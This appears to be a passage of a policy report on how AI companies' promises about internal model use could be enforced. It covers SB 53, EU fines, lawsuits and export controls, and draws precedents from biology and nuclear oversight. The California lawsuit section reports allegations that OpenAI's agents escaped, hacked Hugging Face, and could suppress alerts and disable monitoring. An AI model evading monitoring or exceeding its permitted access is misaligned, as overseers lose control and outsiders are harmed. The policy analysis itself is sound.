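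The clause also doesn't define what counts as a single violation. If a company's framework promised a 14-day wait and its staff used the model for research on all 14 days, the state could argue for one violation or for 14, so the maximum penalty would be $1 million or $14 million. Neither would be large for the companies these duties cover, which all have more than $500 million in annual revenue. For them, $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

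European fines increase with a company's revenue, so a 3% fine for a developer with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can impose the fine itself, and the company can then challenge it in the EU's courts. The Commission can also fine a developer that withholds documents, refuses access to a model or ignores an order to reduce a risk. But it has had these powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026, and to penalize internal research it would first have to show that the AI Act covers such research.

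The Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would instead fine companies at least $1 million for each day of a violation. Unlike a single fixed fine, a daily fine gives a company a reason to stop once it is caught.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that level.

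OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company called the framework's wording ambiguous and had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI hadn't followed it.

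The Midas Project's procedural complaint seems stronger than its complaint about the model's abilities. OpenAI could have amended an unclear rule in its framework before the release, as SB 53 allows, instead of explaining it in a safety report. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and California has since announced no action over the model.

The dispute began because OpenAI published a safety report that outsiders could compare with the framework. A company doesn't have to publish one for a model it uses only internally, so a similar complaint about internal use would probably have to come from an employee or an embedded evaluator.

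### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two laws in its caption, neither of them SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or obstructs a whole community.

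In its deception claim, California treats OpenAI's safety assurances as statements to customers. OpenAI had said that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. California alleges that the company knew its safeguards were inadequate and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit cites a report in which OpenAI disclosed that internally deployed agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

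Bonta wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company has strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI responded to a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, that the state had served on September 29 (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In its complaint, the state says OpenAI provided little more than public information and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it engaged constructively.

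The nuisance claim could matter most for internal deployment, because it doesn't depend on a release or a promise. California argues that the testing itself endangers anyone with a computer on the internet. California's courts have interpreted nuisance broadly, holding paint companies responsible for lead paint they had promoted decades earlier. But an order to end a nuisance requires a danger that still exists, and OpenAI will presumably argue that it has fixed the faults. The claim would also be much harder to make about a research model that endangers nobody until it helps build a more capable one than about agents that have already hacked a company.

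Fines under these consumer laws are small per violation but can add up. The limit for misleading advertising is $2,500 per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*. Both the attorney general and local prosecutors can sue. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A misleading safety page that many customers read could in principle cost a company far more than a breach of SB 53.

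### Other claims over a broken promise

Other states have relied on similar laws. Florida filed a ten-count suit against OpenAI on June 1, seeking up to $10,000 per violation and naming Sam Altman personally (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The state accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*), but the alleged harm came from the public ChatGPT. Fifteen states have also demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

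At the federal level, the FTC can act against deceptive business practices. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball notes reports of an FTC probe into OpenAI and other developers in the autumn of 2026. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order, often by settlement, and can seek fines if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it.

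A promise about internal research fits deception law less well than a promise about privacy. The FTC has to show that the statement was likely to affect customers' decisions, and many subscribers may not care whether Anthropic waits 14 days before using a model for research. Some might prefer that it didn't wait, like the customers who sued over the alleged slowdown pact. A business that chose Claude because it trusted Anthropic's safety commitments would be a better example for the FTC.

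Investors can have a claim even if customers don't. Anthropic has filed a registration statement to sell shares to the public. If that document contains an important false statement, people who buy the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to mislead them. For example, "We do not use a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days" would be false if staff were already doing so. A statement such as "We take safety seriously" is probably too vague to support a claim. A promise isn't a false statement if the company meant it at the time and abandoned it later, so a company faces more risk under securities law when it breaches a commitment secretly than when it drops one openly.

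The investors would also have to show that they lost money. A company that secretly skipped its promised waiting period might produce a better model and see its shares rise, at least until someone found out. If the shares then fell, a court would have to separate the effect of the false statement from everything else that moved the price.

A company can be liable for negligence even if it made no promise. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, explains that courts often judge reasonable care by what other companies in the industry do. If most frontier developers monitored their internal agents, a developer that didn't would be easier to sue after an accident. But following common practice isn't a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that could have warned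 them of a storm, even though few tug owners supplied radios.

One company's 14-day wait is far from an industry custom, and a plaintiff in a negligence suit must also show an injury that the carelessness caused. Hugging Face might be able to show one, but a person who only feared that a company was approaching recursive self-improvement could not. If a company sets itself a strict rule and breaks it, lawyers can also use the rule as evidence against the company, so a cautious legal department may prefer vaguer promises.

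A contract would solve some of these problems. A public promise usually isn't a contract because nobody gives the company anything in return, but the company can make the same promise to someone who does. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it needed California's approval to restructure. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes concessions on safety, and Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the resulting agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The committee can halt releases. A similar agreement could require a waiting period before internal research, but a state has this bargaining power only when a company needs its consent.

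### Federal intervention in 2026

The federal government has also restricted models without a lawsuit. It imposed the June 12 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5. Anthropic complied but disputed the reasoning.

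The government did not publish the order, so Just Security, a website on national security law, initially inferred that it rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* later identified the provision as 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies. It is doubtful that this provision applies, because export rules cover the "release" of controlled technology to foreigners, and someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers, not its weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that treating the answers as the controlled item does not solve this problem, because the letter targeted the models themselves.

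Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that the ban on access expressly included Anthropic's foreign employees, so it also restricted internal use. American staff could still use the models for any task, so the ban was a poor way to prevent recursive self-improvement, but it showed how quickly the government can change who may use a model inside a company.

The controls ended on June 30, after 18 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted to people who shouldn't have them.

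The government intervened again that summer over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes both episodes as improvised regulation prompted by fears of cyberattacks, but does not name a law that the government used in the second. OpenAI may have agreed to a request, since the White House had set up its voluntary system for early government access in June. No public information suggests that the intervention restricted how OpenAI's own staff used the model.

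These powers are a weak penalty for breaking a promise, though companies could see them as a reason to be careful. A company can't easily tell which behaviour will provoke an order or what would end it. It might reasonably conclude that its relationship with the administration matters more than keeping its commitments.

### The lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

On November 12, four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits made a much broader request to the same San Francisco court. They asked it to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on the Unfair Competition Law and seek an order, not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement among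 the five practices the nonprofits call unlawful. An order against that practice would restrict internal deployment more severely than any American law now in force.

Much of the evidence in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the companies. The complaint quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", along with warnings from Altman and Musk. It also cites known incidents, such as unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. The plaintiffs have a point, since a company that has warned of catastrophe for years can hardly claim that one was unforeseeable. But if the warnings help win the case, executives will have a reason to say less about risk in future.

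The suit faces large obstacles. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made that loss easier to show in 2023, when it allowed an organisation to count staff time spent responding to an unlawful practice. The nonprofits also need a legal basis for calling the research unlawful, and no statute prohibits recursive self-improvement. Even a sympathetic judge would have to decide where ordinary AI assistance ends and recursive self-improvement begins, which Congress hasn't defined. California's courts can decline cases that would require them to set complex economic policy.

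Bonta's suit seems more likely to produce an order that affects internal work. A judge could order OpenAI to run its monitoring software on every test without having to decide how fast AI should advance. Under such an order, OpenAI could still use a well-monitored model to build its successor, which the nonprofits want to stop.

### Staff, customers, insurers and government buyers

A company that breaks a promise can lose people it needs. Jan Leike, who helped lead the OpenAI team that never received the computing power it was promised, resigned in May 2024, publicly criticised the company's priorities and joined Anthropic. Researchers at his level are scarce, so losing them harms a company. OpenAI still stayed at the frontier, however, and a company whose AI agents do more of the research may worry less about losing staff.

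Customers have less reason to react, because skipping a waiting period may not make the model they buy any worse, and may even make it better. They can punish a breach only if they hear of it and care about it, and a large business that has built its software around one model can't switch quickly.

Government agencies could give a promise more force by making contracts conditional on it. The Pentagon did the opposite with Anthropic. Early in 2026, it labelled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Zafar (2026) mentions the label in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* as background to the June export controls. Other companies will have noticed that Anthropic was penalized for keeping a restriction.

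An insurer might demand embedded evaluators or a waiting period before covering a developer, because it would have to pay for an accident. This works for moderate losses, but an insurer that covers only the first $1 billion of damage has no financial reason to care whether the total is $2 billion or $200 billion. The nonprofits' complaint notes that Anthropic warned investors in its November 10 filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk of the worst losses.

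### When a breach pays

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a company values each day of early research with its new model at $10 million. Skipping a 14-day wait is then worth $140 million. If G is the gain, F the fine and p the chance that the company has to pay it, a breach pays when

G > p × F.

A $1 million fine never deters this company, because it would come out $139 million ahead even if it were certain to pay. With a $1.5 billion fine, the breach stops paying once p exceeds 140/1,500, or about 9%. Longer waits are more tempting to skip:

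| Wait skipped | Gain | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $140 million | Never deters | Deters if p is above 9% |
| 60 days | $600 million | Never deters | Deters if p is above 40% |
| 90 days | $900 million | Never deters | Deters if p is above 60% |

Before the company pays a fine, someone has to notice the breach, prove it and win the case. If the chances of these are 50%, 40% and 40%, the company pays only 8% of the time, which is less than the 9% needed for a $1.5 billion fine to deter the breach. Delay weakens the fine further. If the company pays three years later and discounts future money by 10% a year, the fine is worth about $1.13 billion today, and the chance of paying has to exceed 12%.

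Making a company give up the profits from a breach doesn't deter it either, unless it is certain to be caught. The company loses the $140 million if the state wins and keeps it otherwise, so on average it still gains. To deter the company, a penalty has to be larger than the profit from the breach.

Most companies obey most laws without weighing the penalty against what they would gain by breaking them. Managers care about their reputations and often about the danger itself, and even a small fine can come with an embarrassing public finding. But a rule for internal deployment has to work on the company most tempted to break it, possibly when that company thinks it is about to win the AI race.

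### Why a stop order may matter more than a fine

Suppose a court finds the same company in breach and bars it from using its newest model for research for 90 days. At $10 million a day, the order costs the company $900 million, even without a fine. The breach stops being profitable once the chance of such an order exceeds 140/900, or about 16%.

A fine of $1.5 billion deters better than this at first, but less well as AI research becomes more valuable. If early use is worth $50 million a day, skipping the 14-day wait gains $700 million, and p has to exceed 47% for the fine to deter. The cost of the 90-day stop rises in proportion, to $4.5 billion, so its threshold is still 16%. Legislators can't know today what a day of research will be worth in 2028, but they don't need that figure to set the length of a stop order.

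A stop order also ends the dangerous use, whereas a company can pay a fine and carry on. This matters most for harms that no payment could repair. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the California law for lacking emergency powers and argues that a federal law would have to include them. If a company defies a court's order, the judge can impose mounting fines for contempt and jail the people responsible.

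But a court is unlikely to act within 14 days. By the time a judge heard the case, the wait would be over and the research finished. An order could still take away what the company gained. In 2021, the FTC required Everalbum, a photo app maker, to delete the algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The FTC had alleged that Everalbum misled users about facial recognition. A court could similarly bar a company from using a model that it built with forbidden research, and the company would then lose the training run as well as its head start. The state would have to prove that the forbidden research was used to build the new model, and the best evidence would be in the company's records.

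## Precedents in biology

Biologists have several times restricted research inside their own laboratories, before there was any product to regulate. In 1974 they stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and nobody is known to have broken that pause. Few AI pledges have been kept as well. But public agencies paid for most of the biologists' work and could make a voluntary pause a condition of funding, whereas AI companies get their money from investors and customers. Stix and colleagues gave work on biological agents particular attention among the industries they compared with AI, because its possible harms, like AI's, can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly.

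### The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed that step after consulting other scientists. Better tools soon made such experiments much easier. In 1973 participants at a scientific conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the Academy put Berg in charge of the study.

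In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One type would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself independently. They asked only for caution with other animal DNA. The pause had no end date and would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They admitted that they were judging a potential rather than a demonstrated risk.

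The signers of the letter calling for the pause included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had done some of the first gene-splicing experiments, so leading researchers were among the first to stop. Nobody inspected laboratories, and the letter threatened no penalty. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* nevertheless describes the pause as "universally observed". *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a federal bioethics commission, also found no known violation.

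The lack of known violations of the pause on recombinant DNA experiments is weaker evidence of compliance because nobody was checking. Still, a biologist would have gained little from breaking the pause in secret. Fredrickson (1991) points out in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists earn credit for a discovery by publishing it with enough evidence for others to confirm it, so anyone who ignored the pause would have had to reveal the violation to benefit. An AI company that skips a waiting period can keep the research secret and still sell a better model.

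Biologists did not keep every promise of this kind. In the early 1970s Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), worried about the hazards of some hybrid viruses that other laboratories wanted. NIH agreed to share such viruses only with researchers who signed a memorandum about them, and Fredrickson records that a number of signatories did not comply with it. The 1974 pause was more public. It was also narrow and lasted only about seven months, and most molecular biology continued as usual.

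### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The pause ended in February 1975 at a conference at Asilomar, California. Berg chose the roughly 150 participants, who came from the United States and twelve other countries. Only a handful worked for companies. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, wrote to the conference that molecular biologists could not regulate this research wisely on their own, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

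On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described what might happen if an experiment hurt someone, including lawsuits and intervention by the Department of Labor. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to agree on rules of their own. The next morning they voted to resume work with safeguards that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. Only four or five people voted against, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

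NIH's new advisory committee adopted the conference's statement the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines followed in June 1976. As Talbot describes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, they prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory to airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A committee at each university oversaw the work, and some experiments also needed NIH's approval.

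The guidelines at first bound only researchers with NIH grants, and other federal agencies then applied them to their own grant holders. Companies could choose whether to comply, and Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that most did. In 1980 NIH set up a formal scheme for voluntary compliance, which protected trade secrets, and 51 companies had registered safety committees by 1983. Companies also asked NIH to approve large-scale production of insulin and other products, although no law required it.

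A later account, the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, says that federal agencies used their regulatory powers to compel private laboratories to comply. Talbot and Johnson, who wrote much closer to the events, both describe compliance as voluntary. But neither mentions inspections of company laboratories, so it is hard to know how well companies followed the rules. The rules were also becoming easier to follow. NIH began relaxing them in December 1978, after experts had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless. By July 1981, it had exempted most work with that strain, which about 80% of studies used.

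From late 1978, NIH revised the guidelines about every three months. Anyone could propose a change. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting, where the committee heard comments and voted. In 1981, two committee members proposed making the guidelines voluntary for everyone and abolishing the penalties. The committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. AI companies also revise their safety frameworks often, but they can do so without a public hearing or an outside vote.

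### What it cost to break the guidelines

The first known breach occurred in early 1977, when Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), cloned the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene to be cloned. He used a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, that NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan attributes the breach to a misunderstanding, made more likely by fierce competition and an understaffed NIH office that often announced decisions by telephone.

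Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, which was less safe than the original. His superiors announced the result at a press conference in May and did not mention the first attempt. The public learned of it in September from a reporter at *Science*. The university and NIH investigated and took no further action. A patent case in the 1990s brought out facts both investigations had missed, because a court could demand documents and testimony.

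In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules by putting recombinant DNA into two patients with a severe blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without permission from his university or NIH. NIH withheld $162,283 from one of his grants and attached conditions to the others. A federal grant appeals board upheld the penalty in GAB (1982), although Cline argued that his university's review had been slow and poorly informed. He also resigned as head of his department. Cook-Deegan thinks the worst damage was to Cline's reputation, a fitting punishment if he had been seeking fame.

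The sum was small, but the penalty threatened Cline's ability to work. NIH could decide whether to continue a grant, so it did not have to sue him or prove how much harm he had done. By contrast, California has to go to court to impose even a $1 million fine under SB 53.

### Cambridge and Congress

A rule tied to grants does not apply to anyone who doesn't receive them. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, dealt with this by legislating for everyone within its borders. In 1976 its council asked for a six-month halt to the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and both universities agreed. The council then appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA, but they heard more than 75 hours of testimony. They recommended letting the research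 resume under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the council made these recommendations law in February 1977. Time's *Doomsday* called the local standards only slightly stricter than NIH's.

Several other towns and two states passed similar laws. Scientists had feared that local rules would conflict, but most of these laws made the NIH guidelines mandatory. The Cambridge board also showed that ordinary people could reach a sensible decision about a technical danger when they had enough time and evidence.

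Congress did much less. Members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, ranging from licences for laboratories to a total moratorium pending a risk assessment. Two bills got through full committees, but none of the 16 reached the floor of either chamber. One dispute was over whether a federal law should override stricter local ones, a question that also divides people over AI today. The case for a law weakened as the evidence of danger did. A 1980 bill would only have required companies and others outside the guidelines to notify the government of their work, and Congress did not act on that either.

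Fredrickson, then NIH's director, preferred guidelines because he could revise them more easily than a law. The history supports his reasoning, since a statute written in 1977 might have locked in precautions that, a few years later, biologists knew were unnecessary. But the guidelines worked out well partly by luck, because the danger turned out to be smaller than people had feared. If it had been larger, companies could have ignored the guidelines, and no federal law on recombinant DNA would have stopped them.

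### Two pauses in flu research

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from person to person. The experiments led to two very different pauses in this kind of research.

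| | Researchers' pause | US funding pause |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | 39 flu researchers, in a public letter | The White House |
| What stopped | Experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals | New federal funding for work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals |
| Planned length | 60 days | Until the government had a new policy |
| Actual length | January 2012 to January 2013 | October 2014 to December 2017 |
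| Who checked | Nobody formally | The agencies that paid for the research |
| Cost of a breach | Reputation, and perhaps future grants | Loss of the grant |

The flu researchers extended their pause because governments had not yet settled the rules for resuming. When they ended it, they told colleagues to restart only in countries that had decided on those rules, so laboratories with American funding had to wait longer. A voluntary pause can therefore outlast its deadline if the people who make it care about its purpose. But the researchers also relied on these governments for most of their funding, and few would have wanted to anger them.

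The government's pause followed a series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten of them, some because they could help against MERS, which was then infecting people in the Middle East. The government could only ask privately funded researchers to pause voluntarily. When the pause ended, a federal panel began reviewing the riskiest proposals before the government funded them. By 2019 the panel had cleared work by Kawaoka and Fouchier without publishing its reasons.

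These funding rules still relied on researchers to report what happened in their laboratories. NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, support coronavirus research in Wuhan on condition that it promptly report any altered virus that grew much faster than the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that the group had failed to report promptly that one altered virus made mice sicker. EcoHealth disputed this. In January 2025, more than three years later, the government barred it from federal funding for five years.

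Privately funded research remained a gap in oversight. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the Covid virus, and NIH asked why they had not consulted it. The university replied that NIH had not paid for the experiments. However, Boston regulates high-risk laboratories regardless of who funds them, and the city's health commission had approved the experiments.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for this kind of dangerous research, one day before a 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the administration missed the deadline. The order also called for a plan to govern research done without federal money, including any new laws needed. More than a decade after the ferret experiments, the United States was still trying to restrict the same work in privately funded laboratories.

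### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order resemble AI companies more than university scientists do, because they have regulated themselves in a commercial market. In 2009 several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Members check each customer and compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms. The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity.

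The other 20% of orders matters more than its share suggests. Suppose members handle 80% of orders and catch 95% of the dangerous ones, while other companies don't screen. A buyer who picked a supplier at random would get past screening 24% of the time (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05), but one who looked for a supplier that doesn't screen would succeed every time. Because screening costs money and takes time, companies that skip it can also charge less and deliver faster.

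Even companies that screen orders can miss dangerous ones. Researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the DNA. Critics fairly replied that the buyer was a genuine biosecurity organisation, so a supplier that checked the customer had some reason to trust the order, but a thief could impersonate such a customer. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign toxins so that common screening software often failed to recognise them. After its makers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

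The US government has mostly tried to influence suppliers through their customers. A 2024 framework would have required researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, more than 16 years after the consortium began, no federal law required American suppliers to screen orders. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar proposed such a requirement early that year, and the European Commission had proposed one in December 2025.

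Laboratories can now buy a benchtop machine and make short pieces of DNA themselves instead of ordering them. A law that applied only to the sale of DNA would not cover this, much as a law about releasing AI models does not cover internal deployment.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. The organisers of an international summit had declared in 2015 that such births would be irresponsible until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Chinese government guidelines from 2003 also prohibited such births but carried no serious penalty.

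A few American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plan in advance. Some advised him against it, but none stopped him or warned the public. This suggests that restrictions on internal research may fail if they rely on colleagues to speak up. Scientists may disapprove of an experiment and still feel bound to keep a confidence, and employees of an AI company may also worry about their contracts and shares.

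He Jiankui's university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Chinese court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It also found that he had forged ethical approval. Editing an embryo for a pregnancy did not itself become a crime in China until March 2021, when it became punishable by up to seven years in prison.

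Almost every scientist in the field had respected the norm, but one exception was enough to break it. In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists responded by calling for a global moratorium on such births. One of them was Paul Berg, who in 1974 had asked individual scientists to stop. This time, he and his co-authors asked governments to make the commitment.

### Which of these conditions AI companies share

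Like the biologists of 1974, AI companies have the advantage of being few in number. An agreement among the five frontier developers that signed the White House Accord would need fewer people to consent than Asilomar did. But small numbers help only if each company can trust the others, and trust was easier for the biologists because they published their work.

NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support from anyone who broke the rules. The US government buys AI services, but frontier AI companies could survive without its contracts. The suppliers of chips and data centres come closest to NIH's position, because a company cannot train a frontier model without them. But a chip maker earns more when its customers do more research, whereas NIH had no profits to lose by cutting off a scientist.

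The biologists of 1974 competed mainly for discoveries and prizes. The commercial race began after the pause ended. Boyer, who signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and the breach at UCSF came a year later, when several groups were racing to clone insulin. Cook-Deegan doubts that scientists would have followed the guidelines so well if the rules had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically suspect. AI companies already have far more money at stake than the biologists did when they agreed to pause.

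The pause requested in the 1974 letter was also easier to define and to finish. Biologists could tell whether an experiment would put a new resistance gene into a bacterium, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI experiment aims to make future models more capable. Biologists could also test one strain of *E. coli*, find it harmless and rely on that result for years. Each new frontier model can do things the last one could not, so a company has to repeat its tests every time. Under a waiting period, AI companies would therefore have to stop again with every generation of models, while the biologists had to stop only once.

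## Precedents in nuclear power, chemicals and aviation

Nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft factories carry out dangerous operations every day, so they need continuous checking rather than a single pause like the biologists'. In the United States, all three industries have done some of this checking themselves. Nuclear operators set up an inspection body that has a good record. Chemical companies graded themselves for years, but this did not make their pollution fall any faster. Boeing employees approved much of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf, and two of the aircraft later crashed.

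### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the utilities that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. A federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses reactors and enforces minimum standards. INPO sets higher standards, but it can't fine a plant or shut it down.

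Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes engineers and managers from other companies' plants. It watches control-room shifts and maintenance work, questions the staff and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them among the industry's chief executives. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 book on the industry after the accident, describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the assembled executives every plant's grade, starting with the best. Low grades also cost money. The plant owners' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

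Embarrassment and insurance premiums did not always make companies fix safety problems. INPO warned Philadelphia Electric for years about poor discipline at its Peach Bottom plant, but little changed. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then harshly criticised the company's plan for restarting it, and the two most senior executives left in 1988. INPO's criticism had far more effect once the plant was closed and losing money.

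King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), repeat Rees's description of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By their count, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had twice shown the NRC INPO's assessment of a plant. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

American reactors became much more reliable. In 1980 the typical reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation (nearly ten months). By 2000 it had none. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from 56% to 88% of what they could have generated at full power. Rees considers INPO highly successful, but it is hard to establish how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator belonged, so there are no non-members to compare with, and the NRC also tightened its rules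 after Three Mile Island.

The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it looks. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, cites a 1980s NRC estimate of about a 50-50 chance of a severe accident within 20 years. At those odds, the country would have had a one-in-four chance (0.5 × 0.5) of going 40 years without one even if safety had never improved.

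Competition has not ruined the arrangement either. INPO's early members were mostly local monopolies that could pass the cost of safety on to their customers. Around 2000, utilities sold nearly half of US reactors to companies that charged market prices for electricity. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety at these plants did not get worse on most measures. One likely reason is that a badly run reactor shuts down often and earns nothing while it is idle. AI companies can't count on this link between safety and income, because a misaligned research agent may keep producing valuable work.

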